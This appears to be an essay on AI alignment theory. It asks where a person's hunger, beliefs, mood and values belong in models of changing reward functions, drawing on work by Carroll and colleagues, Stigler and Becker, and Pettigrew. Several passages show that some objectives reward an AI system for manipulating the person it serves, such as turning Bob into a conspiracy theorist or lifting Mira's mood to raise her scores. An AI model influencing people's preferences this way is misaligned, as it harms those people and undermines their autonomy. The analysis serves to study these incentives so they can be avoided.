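# Which Internal Human States Belong in the State and Which in the Preference Parameter

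## The question and the formal model in which it is asked

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Researchers in the field usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that gives every possible event a number, higher for events the person prefers. The number depends on facts about the world, such as whether there is bread in the house. It also depends on facts about the person, such as whether she is hungry, what she believes about the bread, what mood she is in, and what she values. Researchers have not settled how a model should represent these facts about the person, and the choice affects what a system built on the model will try to do.

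Suppose a person wants breakfast at eight o'clock, eats it, and no longer wants breakfast at nine. We could say that her preferences changed. We could also say that they stayed the same, because she always wanted breakfast when hungry and not when full, and only her situation changed. Now suppose someone asks her at nine to order food for the next morning, and she orders almost nothing. We could then also say that she misreported what she wants because she was full when she ordered.

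In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss the case of the second breakfast and call it debatable whether the person's reward has changed. They connect it to an older dispute in economics, in which Harsanyi (1953) and Stigler and Becker (1977) asked whether temporary factors count as changes in taste. They contribute a formal model in which the question can be stated precisely.

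### Decision processes and learned rewards

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model with four parts. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Some authors write R(s, a) instead, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two forms as interchangeable. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over the process's H steps.

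Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the parts of the model with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy turns the heater on below 70 and off at 70 or above. Nothing in this model represents the person in the room. If she gets a fever and wants the room at 75, the reward function no longer matches her preference, and the designer has to decide where in the model to represent the fever.

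Nobody can write down a reward function for most of what people want from an AI assistant, so developers learn one from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, to their choices. Lambert describes the usual method, which assumes that a person picks option A over option B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5; if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88. Developers then train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This model of choice is called the Bradley–Terry model or, in the alignment literature, Boltzmann rationality, and it assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

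*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) observes that most developers train a single reward model on pooled comparisons. Yet one person's judgements can shift with experience or in new contexts.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that there is only one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). S and A are as before. Θ is a set of preference parameters, and each θ selects one reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) from a family. The transition function becomes T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), so an action can change the person as well as the world. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with a single θ.

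In the leading example, an AI system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The world state never changes. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural condition if the system then leaves him alone. Natural Bob assigns exposure a reward of −100, while conspiracy-theorist Bob assigns it +100. Each reward function also covers events that happen while Bob is in the other condition. Natural Bob wants to be left alone even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and conspiracy-theorist Bob wants exposure even if he returns to his natural condition. Cross-state evaluation means using the reward function of one internal state to score what happens in another. The notation allows this because the θ in R_θ need not be the θ_t that the person has at the time.

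The definition of a DR-MDP does not specify which θ should score which transition. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to specify this and find flaws in all of them.

### What the reward function of a person is

In an MDP for a board game, the reward function is the game's score. A person has no such score, so Carroll and colleagues define the reward function informally. R_θ is the function that the best available reward-learning technique would return if applied to a person in cognitive state θ to learn how she would currently evaluate any transition. "Cognitive state" covers anything internal that affects the evaluation, potentially including preferences, values, beliefs and emotions, and they use the term interchangeably with "preference parameter."

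By this definition, people's reward functions change. Applying the technique to the same person twice, eighty years apart, will almost certainly give different results. The results will also differ between eight and nine in the morning if the technique doesn't account for hunger. The Bradley–Terry model explains a choice only by the difference between two scores, so any lasting influence on the choices affects the scores. Carroll and colleagues collect examples in which a learner may conclude that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who had said she did not want a doughnut prefers to eat one. Beliefs also affect the scores, because the usual techniques assume that people have full information when they give feedback. If a person refuses a good meal because they falsely believe it has gone off, the learner infers that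 they dislike the meal.

Carroll and colleagues know this, which is why they speak of cognitive states where others would speak of preferences. They defend the definition by arguing that no better one is available. Recovering a "true" reward function would require either an accurate model of how human feedback goes wrong or feedback from a person in an ideal condition, fully informed and calm, and they consider both out of reach.

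That is a fair reason to study reward functions as learners return them. But the definition then cannot answer the breakfast question, because the answer depends on the learning technique. A learner that records hunger separately will show no change between eight and nine, while one that ignores hunger will show a large one. Some apparent differences in reward functions may also come from how the question is worded. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one group of participants answered the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" while others answered versions written to favour a particular formal model of preference. Rewording shifted the answers, though not reliably towards the intended model, and the experiment gave only weak support to the hypothesis behind it.

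### Mira and the soup

In a small example for comparing the alternatives, an assistant can serve Mira chicken soup or do nothing. Mira is hungry or full, believes the soup is good or spoiled, is in a good or low mood, and eats meat or is vegetarian. These four facts give sixteen possible internal states.

If Mira is vegetarian, soup scores −10. If she eats meat but believes the soup has spoiled, it scores −8. If she eats meat and believes the soup is good, it scores +6 when she is hungry and −2 when she is full. Having nothing scores 0. A good mood adds 1 to all of these scores.

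| Mira's condition | Soup, low mood | Nothing, low mood | Soup, good mood | Nothing, good mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | −10 | 0 | −9 | +1 |
| Eats meat, believes the soup spoiled | −8 | 0 | −7 | +1 |
| Eats meat, believes the soup good, hungry | +6 | 0 | +7 | +1 |
| Eats meat, believes the soup good, full | −2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

These are Mira's own evaluations at the moment of serving. They depend on whether she believes the soup is spoiled, not on its actual condition, which is part of the world state. The table does not specify cross-state evaluations, such as the score that Mira, hungry now, would give to soup that arrives after she has eaten.

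Suppose a developer fits one score for soup to Mira's choices between soup and nothing, without recording whether she is hungry. She eats meat and trusts the soup throughout, and she is hungry for half of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she takes the soup 99.8 per cent of the time when hungry and 11.9 per cent of the time when full, or about 56 per cent overall. The score that best fits these choices is roughly +0.23, which represents a slight preference for soup that Mira has neither when hungry nor when full.

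### Three places for an internal fact

To do better, the developer has to account for hunger in the model. The developer can put it in the evaluated state, which is everything that a single fixed reward function takes as input, or in the preference parameter, where it selects one of several reward functions. The developer can also treat hunger's effect as feedback error, which is a part of the person's expressed evaluation that does not reflect what she wants.

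If hunger is part of the evaluated state, Mira has one reward function, which assigns soup a value of 6 when she is hungry and −2 when she is full, and lunch does not change her preferences. If hunger is part of the preference parameter, she has two reward functions, and lunch switches her from one to the other. Either notation can reproduce the table, so the arithmetic alone does not determine which to use.

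Published models divide the internal facts differently. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shape what people want, treats a person's beliefs about the world as a separate variable from her preferences and groups them with the world state as the context of her decision. It lists hunger among the things that change preferences. Under this scheme, Mira's suspicion of the soup belongs to her context, while her hunger alters what she prefers. The state in such a model also reflects values. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2025) argues that human values lie partly in how people divide up the possibilities. A set of states that distinguishes soup with meat from soup without it already reflects somebody's concern with the difference.

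Mira's vegetarianism looks like the natural candidate for the preference parameter. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI assistants keep up with users whose lives change, uses a model of this kind. Its reward is R(x, r; u_t), where x is the context of the conversation, r is the assistant's response and u_t is a list of the user's current preferences, which stays constant until a life event alters it. To decide how often life events should alter the list, the team followed 160 people for 13 weeks. The participants named something new they planned to do, rated six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

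So evaluations can shift a good deal within two weeks, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone which internal fact changed. Someone who takes up running and then rates it three points lower may care less about fitness, may have found that running hurts her knees, or may have filled in the second survey on a bad day. A model that puts all three changes into u_t does not separate values, beliefs and moods.

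Feedback error is the obvious place to put mood. When Mira is hungry and cheerful and scores the soup at 7, the model can attribute 6 points to the soup and 1 to her cheerfulness, and keep only the 6. Beliefs can go there too. If the soup is fresh but a hungry Mira, in a low mood, scores it at −8 because she thinks it is spoiled, the model can record +6 and attribute the 14-point difference to her mistake. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) treats internal states this way when it assigns labelling work to people. Drawing on earlier psychological studies, it assumes that better mood and less fatigue go with better performance, and it considers both alongside each person's past accuracy. This makes sense when a label is right or wrong. For the soup, the only source of a correct score is Mira herself, so calling part of her evaluation an error requires a standard for what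 she would have said without it. That standard is fairly clear for a false belief about the soup, but much less clear for hunger, since neither the hungry Mira nor the full one is evidently the accurate one.

Carroll and colleagues keep the DR-MDP neutral on where these internal states belong. They think changes in visceral factors, beliefs and satiation should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function, though they expect that modellers will often be unable to separate the two and will have to count them anyway. The choice matters because, by their definition, a system influences a person's reward function when θ evolves differently from how it would have evolved had the system done nothing. If hunger is part of θ, an assistant that serves Mira her soup and leaves her full has influenced her reward function in the same formal sense as the system that turns Bob into a conspiracy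 theorist.

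## What changes when a variable moves from the state to the preference parameter

A modeller can always treat θ as one more component of the state. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), and a single reward function replaces the family R_θ if we define it by

R((s, θ), a, (s′, θ′)) = R_θ(s, a, s′).

For Mira, this means merging two tables, one for when she is hungry and one for when she is full, into one table with an extra column for hunger. Conversely, fixing θ in a single function whose score does not depend on θ′ recovers one member of the family.

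Both versions reproduce Mira's scores at the moment of serving, so they predict the same choices then. They differ only when Mira, in one condition, judges an event that will happen while she is in another. In the table below, she eats meat, trusts the soup and is in a low mood.

| Mira when she judges | Mira when the soup arrives | Score if hunger is only in the evaluated state | Score if hunger is only in the preference parameter |
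|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | +6 | +6 |
| Hungry | Full | −2 | +6 |
| Full | Hungry | +6 | −2 |
| Full | Full | −2 | −2 |

If hunger is in the evaluated state, the score depends on whether Mira is hungry when the soup arrives, but if hunger is in the preference parameter, the score depends on whether she is hungry when she judges the soup, because hunger then enters R_θ(s, a, s′) only through θ. Choosing where to put hunger therefore commits the modeller to an answer in the two middle rows. We could test that answer by asking Mira after lunch to score soup for the next morning, although her fullness might distort what she says. A modeller who does not want to commit can put her hunger when the soup arrives in s and her hunger when she judges it in θ.

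Bob fits the last column, since natural Bob objects even to exposure that would happen while he is a conspiracy theorist. If we move his condition into the state and keep only the scores he gives at the time, the model can't record that objection, even though it is still a fact about him.

The single function does have one advantage in taking θ′ as an input, because a modeller can then give a low score to the fact that someone has changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notation only indirectly expresses what a person thinks about being influenced, and they suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

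### Whose evaluation counts

Bob's two reward functions disagree, so the modeller has to decide which one to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues express this decision as an objective U(ξ), which assigns a number to each trajectory ξ, the full record of world states, preference parameters and actions over H steps. Real-time reward scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step. Initial reward scores every step by the function the person has at the start, and final reward uses the one they have at the end.

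The next table applies these objectives to a three-step example in which Bob starts in his natural condition. Natural Bob scores being left alone at 10, and conspiracy-theorist Bob scores it at −100.

| Objective | Sum over t = 0, …, H − 1 of | Expose Bob three times | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
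| Initial reward | R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final reward | R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob scores the first exposure and conspiracy-theorist Bob scores the other two, so the system does best by making him a conspiracy theorist. Over two steps, leaving him alone would score 20 and exposing him 0, but from three steps on, exposure scores higher by a growing margin. Under final reward, exposure is better even over a single step, because Bob judges it with the preferences it gave him. Under initial reward, leaving him alone is better, but only because he starts out natural. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would be to keep exposing him and to draw him back in if he lost interest.

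Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives by comparison with inaction. If the system does nothing, the person may go through various sequences θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}, and they call the probability distribution over these sequences the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution, even as a side effect. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward. Real-time reward over three steps creates such an incentive in Bob's case, because the only optimal policy makes him a conspiracy theorist from the second step on, whereas he would otherwise have stayed natural.

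They also prove that such incentives are hard to avoid under real-time reward. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions and can switch from one to the other but not back. Suppose also that the average reward per step after the switch can exceed the best average available without it. Then every optimal policy causes the switch if the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost by switching is fixed while the gain grows with each step.

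Optimizing initial reward can also create influence incentives. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him averse to it. A system that serves his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is a poet.

The other five objectives they compare are natural shifts reward, which uses the reward functions the person would have had without the system; constrained real-time reward, which allows only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged; myopic reward, which optimizes only one step ahead; privileged reward, which applies one chosen θ throughout; and ParetoUD. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function, and no other policy that meets this condition scores higher under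 one reward function without scoring lower under another.

Where we put a variable matters because influence in this sense requires a change in θ. If we put Bob's condition in the state, the model has only one reward function, and no policy can influence it. Exposing him is still the best policy under real-time reward, and he still becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the definition no longer counts that as influence. This works well for hunger, since feeding someone doesn't tamper with her preferences, but it excludes Bob's change, which the definition was meant to catch.

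### The objective comes before the notation

The single function does not by itself settle whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues consider two things a modeller might mean by it. She may mean that θ_t scores step t, which is real-time reward. The notation does not favour that choice, because the function takes both θ_t and θ_{t+1} as inputs, and their scores differ by 200 points at Bob's first exposure. Or she may mean only that the score depends on θ somehow. In that case she has not yet chosen an objective, and she has given up a convenient way of writing down the candidates.

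Once the modeler has chosen an objective, she can always return to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any objective U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The MDP's state at time t is the whole history (s_0, θ_0, a_0, …, s_t, θ_t), and each transition adds the latest action, world state and parameter. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ) for the complete trajectory ξ. Each trajectory's total reward in the MDP therefore equals its value in the DR-MDP, so the same policies are optimal in both.

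The new model needs a larger state. Bob has two conditions, but the model needs seven histories to cover three decisions and about a million to cover twenty. Some objectives need much less. Real-time reward only requires adding the current θ to the state, and initial reward also requires θ_0. For final reward, we could keep a running total under each reward function, which in Bob's case means two extra numbers. Carroll and colleagues leave a general account of these shortcuts to future work.

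We can always rewrite a problem with changing rewards as one with a fixed reward, so we can't tell from the existence of a fixed reward function whether a person's preferences changed. The theorem assumes that U(ξ) is given, so we can't use it to choose U(ξ).

Real-time reward also requires comparing scores across cognitive states, which the data may not support. In another example, a person in one cognitive state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other state, which the influence action brings about, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet over three steps inaction earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a system that maximizes real-time reward influences her against that preference.

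Her second reward function is the first plus 20. This constant doesn't affect her choices within one state, and it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so a learner cannot infer it from those choices. But if both states share one function and the system can move her between them, the constant determines which state the system favors. Mira's good mood adds 1 to all her scores, which would give an assistant the same kind of reason to put her in that mood.

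A defender of real-time reward may answer that if Bob's numbers are correct, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best, and if it isn't best, natural Bob should have given exposure a lower score. Over H steps, continual exposure earns 100(H − 1) minus the penalty natural Bob assigns to the first exposure, while leaving him alone earns 10H. The penalty must therefore exceed 90H − 100, which is 170 for three steps and 800 for ten. Carroll and colleagues reply that conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and natural Bob could respond to that, without end. They liken this to strategic voting. Their reply seems to me to follow only if the scores are reports that each Bob can adjust. If the scores measured something on a common scale, neither Bob could inflate them, but nobody has shown how to obtain such a scale.

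### Constant tastes in economics

Economists tried to keep one fixed utility function long before the question arose in AI alignment. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their model, a household combines its purchases with time and skill to produce what they call commodities, and its utility depends on these commodities rather than directly on the purchases.

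Stigler and Becker's leading example in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" is a person who comes to like good music by listening to it. Her utility is U(M, Z), where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else. M depends on the time she spends on music and on her music capital, a trained capacity for appreciating it. That capital depends on her education and on how much music she appreciated earlier. As it grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time and she consumes more of it. An observer might say that she has acquired a taste for music, but her experience has changed the state that U evaluates, while U itself has stayed the same.

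Stigler and Becker similarly argue that advertising changes what consumers believe, correctly or not, about what a product will do for them. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it creates desires. If a necklace costs 100 and advertising raises the prestige it seems to bring from one unit to two, then on Stigler and Becker's account the price of a unit of prestige falls from 100 to 50, and the buyer's desire for prestige stays the same.

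Stigler and Becker argue that their model is more than a different way of talking because it has its own implications. In their model, a firm can gain from advertising even in a perfectly competitive market, which the conventional analysis denies. An addict's use of heroin can also rise while the euphoria she gets from it falls, provided her demand for euphoria responds little to its cost. They concede that nobody can prove the hypothesis of stable tastes directly, and that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables in the household's production functions. They defend the translation because it forces economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, whereas a change in taste can explain anything.

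That is a good reason to move a variable into the state when predicting behaviour, but a weaker one when deciding what would be good for someone. Stigler and Becker conclude that a person who accurately foresees the harm of heroin and takes it anyway has more utility than if someone had prevented her. This conclusion relies on a single utility function covering her whole life. If addiction instead changed θ, she might rate the addicted years very differently before and during them, and we would need an objective before we could say which life was better. Their model already has one, which is real-time reward with experience in the state. It adds up the values of the same function at successive dates, each with the capital the person has by then, and they remark that stable preferences, applied consistently, rule out discounting the later dates.

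### The Unchanging Utility Solution

Philosophers have considered the same move for values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls it the Unchanging Utility Solution and begins with an easy case. On Monday a friend offers to bring you ice cream on Friday. You prefer lemon sorbet to dark chocolate at the start of the week and chocolate to sorbet at the end, so you should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew accepts that your values need not change during the week, since you value the pleasure of eating throughout and only its source changes. In the terms of Mira's table, you agree on Monday with the judgement you will make on Friday about Friday's ice cream, so the day of the week can go into the state.

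He then considers Aneri, who must choose between working as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job suits those values well and would not change them. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

What does Aneri value throughout, the way you value the pleasure of eating? *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) raises the same question about adopting a child. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may want physical pleasure at both ages, but it is unclear what constant preference would lead someone to want no children before adopting and to want to be a parent afterwards.

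Pettigrew suggests that the most natural candidate is getting what one prefers or endorses. He grants that this yields a definite procedure, though it may look like mere relabelling because what Aneri endorses still changes. For each moment of a possible life, we ask how far that moment gives her what she prefers then, and we combine the answers, perhaps by adding them. If we add them, we have real-time reward again.

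One of Pettigrew's two objections to the procedure concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will care strongly about having written one and little about the process, but once she finishes, she will no longer care about having written it. The procedure evaluates what she has at each moment only by her standards at that moment. While she is writing she does not have a finished novel, and once she has one she does not value it, so the project adds no value at any moment. Yet it is surely not irrational to work towards something you value, even if you know you will value it less when it is done, so the procedure gives the wrong answer.

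The best reply, which Pettigrew considers, is to let the self at each moment score the whole life and then add up those scores. Chinara's selves who are writing the book can then give credit to the finished book. Pettigrew does not object to this version, but it is no longer a theory on which values stay the same, because her values at each moment change and only the total she uses for decisions is constant. The calculation also needs cross-state evaluations, since each self judges moments at which she has other values.

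But the reply does not protect Bob. If the system exposes him three times, his natural self scores the whole sequence at −300 and his two later selves score it at +300 each, which totals 300. Leaving him alone totals only 90, because each of his three natural selves scores that sequence at 30.

Aneri's case supports the other objection. The procedure scores each moment only by how well it fits the values she has at that moment. Police work will fit her later values slightly better than conservation would fit her present ones. So the procedure requires her to join the police, and would still require this however much her values had to change for the same small gain. But someone who would accept any change in her values for a little more satisfaction hardly seems to have those values. Pettigrew concludes that the procedure leaves out what a person values now.

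A defender can point out that giving present values a veto would trap people in them, and Pettigrew wants to leave room for escaping one's current values. Letting each self score the whole life gives Aneri's present values some weight, though no more than her values at any later moment. I think the objection is stronger when the person choosing is not the one who will change, because the system that exposes Bob decides for him whether to risk becoming someone else, while Aneri can decide that for herself.

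Pettigrew distinguishes Aneri's local utilities, which express what she values at a time, from her decision-making utilities, which she should use to choose. He agrees that one function would be enough if utilities only summarized a person's preferences, because her present preferences would already include how much she cares about her future values. But he takes utilities to be real attitudes that explain preferences, which is why he needs both kinds. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the two separate cleanly. They suggest that Natural Bob's score for exposure already reflects how much he wants to consider the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist. Their doubt seems justified for reward functions learned from feedback, since a rating does not separate the local part from the part that allows for other selves.

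### Uncertainty about one's own utilities

A person may also not know which utility function she has, or will have. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that this is a problem for decision theory, because people cannot evaluate some experiences before having them. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* illustrates the problem with a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the person wins a slice of toast with Vegemite, which she has never tasted. If it lands tails, she loses £1. She cannot calculate the bet's expected utility because she does not know how much she would like the toast.

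Pettigrew's answer is to redescribe her uncertainty about her utilities as uncertainty about the world. Let u_1, …, u_n be the utility functions she might have. She splits each possible state of the world S into finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is u_i", and defines the utility of an act A in such a state as

u(A ∧ S ∧ my utility function is u_i) = u_i(A ∧ S).

Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the toast is worth 5 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −3. Suppose also that losing £1 is worth −1 and declining the bet is worth 0. The expected utility is then 2.6 for the toast and 0.8 for the bet, so she should accept.

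Paul objects that such probabilities must come from other people's reports, so a person who relies on them does not choose authentically. Pettigrew replies that the person uses the reports as evidence about herself. If she learned that the people surveyed differed drastically from her in everything else they valued, she would stop relying on their reports. She would have no reason to stop if she were merely deferring to the majority.

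The redescription works because one of the u_i is hers and she does not know which. When her utilities change, more than one of them is hers, at different times, and knowing all of them would not tell her which to use. Pettigrew therefore includes in each outcome a local utility function lu for every moment of her life, and sets her utility for the outcome as a whole equal to the weighted sum

β_1 lu_1(A ∧ S) + … + β_n lu_n(A ∧ S).

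Putting all the weight on the first moment gives initial reward, and putting it all on the last gives final reward. Equal weights give the version of the Unchanging Utility Solution in which each self scores the whole life. Real-time reward does not fit the formula because each self scores only its own moment.

Pettigrew leaves open how much weight a person gives each of her selves. She could give more weight to selves whose values resemble her present ones, which would allow a left-wing voter to discount the opinions she may hold if she moves to the right. But the same rule could lead someone without children to decide against adoption merely because a parent's values are far from her own. She also can't settle the matter by asking which values she would prefer to have, since adopting a child may change that preference too.

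## Defining a sufficient statistic for reward-relevant internal states

Every objective for combining a person's selves, from real-time reward to Pettigrew's weighted sum, assumes that the modeller has a list of the reward functions the person might have. To write that list for Mira, the modeller must decide how finely to describe her. She has only sixteen internal states because the example leaves out nearly everything about her, such as how well she slept and whether she has a song stuck in her head. Most of these facts don't affect what she thinks of soup. The modeller wants the smallest description that still determines her evaluations, and statistics and control theory both have precise versions of this idea.

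### Sufficiency in statistics

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term "sufficient statistic" in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). Hand (2015) explains in *From evidence to understanding* that Fisher distinguished a parameter, such as a coin's unknown probability of landing heads, from a statistic, such as the proportion of heads in a series of tosses. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if it contains all the sample's information about the parameter.

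Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and we toss it ten times. Each sequence with six heads has probability p⁶(1 − p)⁴, and there are 210 such sequences. Once we know that six tosses came up heads, each of these sequences has probability 1/210 whatever p is, so the order of heads and tails gives no further information about p. The number of heads is therefore sufficient. It is also minimal, meaning that we cannot compress it further without losing information about p. A given sequence with six heads is (1 − p)/p times as probable as a given sequence with seven. Since this ratio depends on p, we would lose information about p by treating the two sequences alike.

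This result holds only if the tosses are independent. If the coin tended to repeat its last result, the order would matter too. Fisher's correction of the astronomer Arthur Eddington also depends on an assumption. Eddington had claimed that the best way to estimate the spread of a normal distribution was to average the absolute deviations from the mean. Fisher showed that the average of the squared deviations contains all the information about the spread. If the data followed a Laplace distribution instead, the average absolute deviation would be the sufficient statistic.

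### Summaries that fix a person's evaluations

To carry the idea over to a person, let m be her full internal state and let R_m(s, a, s′) be the score she gives a transition when she is in that state. Let X be the set of transitions that the modeller considers. A summary φ(m) is reward-sufficient for X if

φ(m) = φ(m′) implies R_m(x) = R_{m′}(x) for every x in X.

The coin analogy is inexact in one respect. The number of heads only helps us estimate p, whereas φ(m) determines the scores.

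The full internal state is always reward-sufficient, though useless as a summary. The minimal reward-sufficient summary groups two internal states together exactly when they give the same reward function on X. Every other reward-sufficient summary is at least as fine, because it cannot merge two states whose reward functions differ.

This definition adapts a condition from control theory to a person's internal state. Carroll and colleagues come close to it when they sketch a way to learn reward functions by pooling feedback from people who share a cognitive state. These people need to be alike only enough to specify their reward functions, which is what reward sufficiency requires. If the groups are too coarse, pooling fails as it did for the developer who ignored Mira's hunger.

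The table below applies the definition to Mira when the only options are chicken soup and nothing. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry model.

| Group | Internal states in the group, for each mood | Score for soup minus score for nothing | How often she chooses soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 4 | −10 | About 1 time in 22,000 |
| Eats meat, believes the soup spoiled | 2 | −8 | About 1 time in 3,000 |
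| Eats meat, believes the soup good, hungry | 1 | +6 | 99.8% |
| Eats meat, believes the soup good, full | 1 | −2 | 11.9% |

If Mira is vegetarian, neither her hunger nor her opinion of the soup changes her scores, so four internal states share one reward function. If she eats meat but believes the soup has spoiled, her hunger makes no difference. That leaves four reward functions in each mood, or eight in all.

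Mira's good mood adds 1 to both options, so it never changes which one she prefers or by how much. If we treat reward functions that differ by a constant as the same, the eight functions become four. If we also ignore positive scaling, the three that rank soup below having nothing become one, which leaves one group where Mira wants the soup and one where she doesn't.

Which differences should count depends on what the model is for. We can infer the scale of Mira's reward from her choices within a mood, since doubling the gap between two options changes how often she chooses each. We can't infer a constant added to every reward from those choices, but it still matters under real-time reward if the system can change her mood. Under initial reward, one function scores every step, so its constant adds the same total to every policy and never matters.

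A summary that predicts what someone will do may therefore not be reward-sufficient. Mira makes the same choices in both moods, so a summary built only to predict her choices would leave out her mood, even though her mood changes every score. Predictive state representations can have a similar gap. They summarise a system's history by what it implies about future observations, which may not determine the rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) extends the method to model rewards as well.

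Reward sufficiency can also require more detail than the data can supply. To tell whether Mira is vegetarian or suspicious from her choices between soup and nothing, a developer would have to distinguish a 1 in 22,000 rate of taking the soup from a 1 in 3,000 rate. Over any realistic number of meals, she would look in either case like someone who never takes the soup.

### Planning ahead needs a finer summary

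Suppose the assistant can serve chicken soup tomorrow only if it buys the ingredients today, which loses Mira 0.3 points. Her hunger, her opinion of the soup and her diet each stay the same until tomorrow with probability 0.9 and reverse with probability 0.1. Each changes independently of the others and of anything the assistant does. These numbers are invented, but the probabilities describe facts that tend to persist and can change.

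Mira is vegetarian today. She will want the soup tomorrow only if by then she eats meat, trusts the soup and is hungry. If all three are true, the soup is worth 6 points to her.

| Vegetarian Mira today | Probability that she wants the soup tomorrow | Expected value of having it available | Should the assistant buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, trusts the soup | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.486 | Yes |
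| Full, trusts the soup | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.054 | No |
| Hungry, suspects the soup | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.054 | No |
| Full, suspects the soup | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.006 | No |

Mira gives today's soup the same score in all four states, but the best action today depends on which state she is in. An assistant that knows only that she is vegetarian, and thinks the four states equally likely, calculates an expected value of 0.15 and does not buy. If she is hungry and trusts the soup, she loses 0.186 points on average because of this mistake.

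For planning, the summary must meet a second condition. Together with the world state and the action, φ must determine the probabilities of the next φ and the next world state, so that knowing the rest of m would not change them. The vegetarian group fails this condition. The group of meat-eaters who suspect the soup also fails, because the hungry ones have a probability of 0.081 of wanting it tomorrow and the full ones only 0.009. After we split both groups, each combination of hunger, belief and diet has its own group, which increases the number of groups from four to eight.

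This summary can leave out mood as long as the assistant cannot affect it and mood does not affect the other three facts. If the assistant can cheer her up and the objective is real-time reward, the constant matters again and the summary must distinguish all sixteen states.

The choice of objective also affects the second condition. Real-time reward scores tomorrow's soup by Mira's preferences tomorrow, so the assistant has to predict them, whereas initial reward scores it by her preferences today. If vegetarian Mira gives −10 to any chicken soup, including soup she would eat after giving up vegetarianism, then under initial reward the assistant should not buy the soup in any of the four cases and doesn't need to tell them apart.

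### Information states and state abstraction

The two conditions come from the theory of control under partial observation, where a controller sees only some of what is going on in a system. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller with a history H_t of past observations and actions. The controller compresses this history into a summary Z_t = σ_t(H_t). They call Z_t an information state if it satisfies

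E[R_t | H_t, A_t] = E[R_t | Z_t, A_t],

P(Z_{t+1} | H_t, A_t) = P(Z_{t+1} | Z_t, A_t),

where A_t is the action and R_t the reward. That is, the summary must predict the reward as well as the full history does, and it must predict its own next value as well as the full history does. They prove that a controller that plans with such a summary does as well as one that plans with the whole history.

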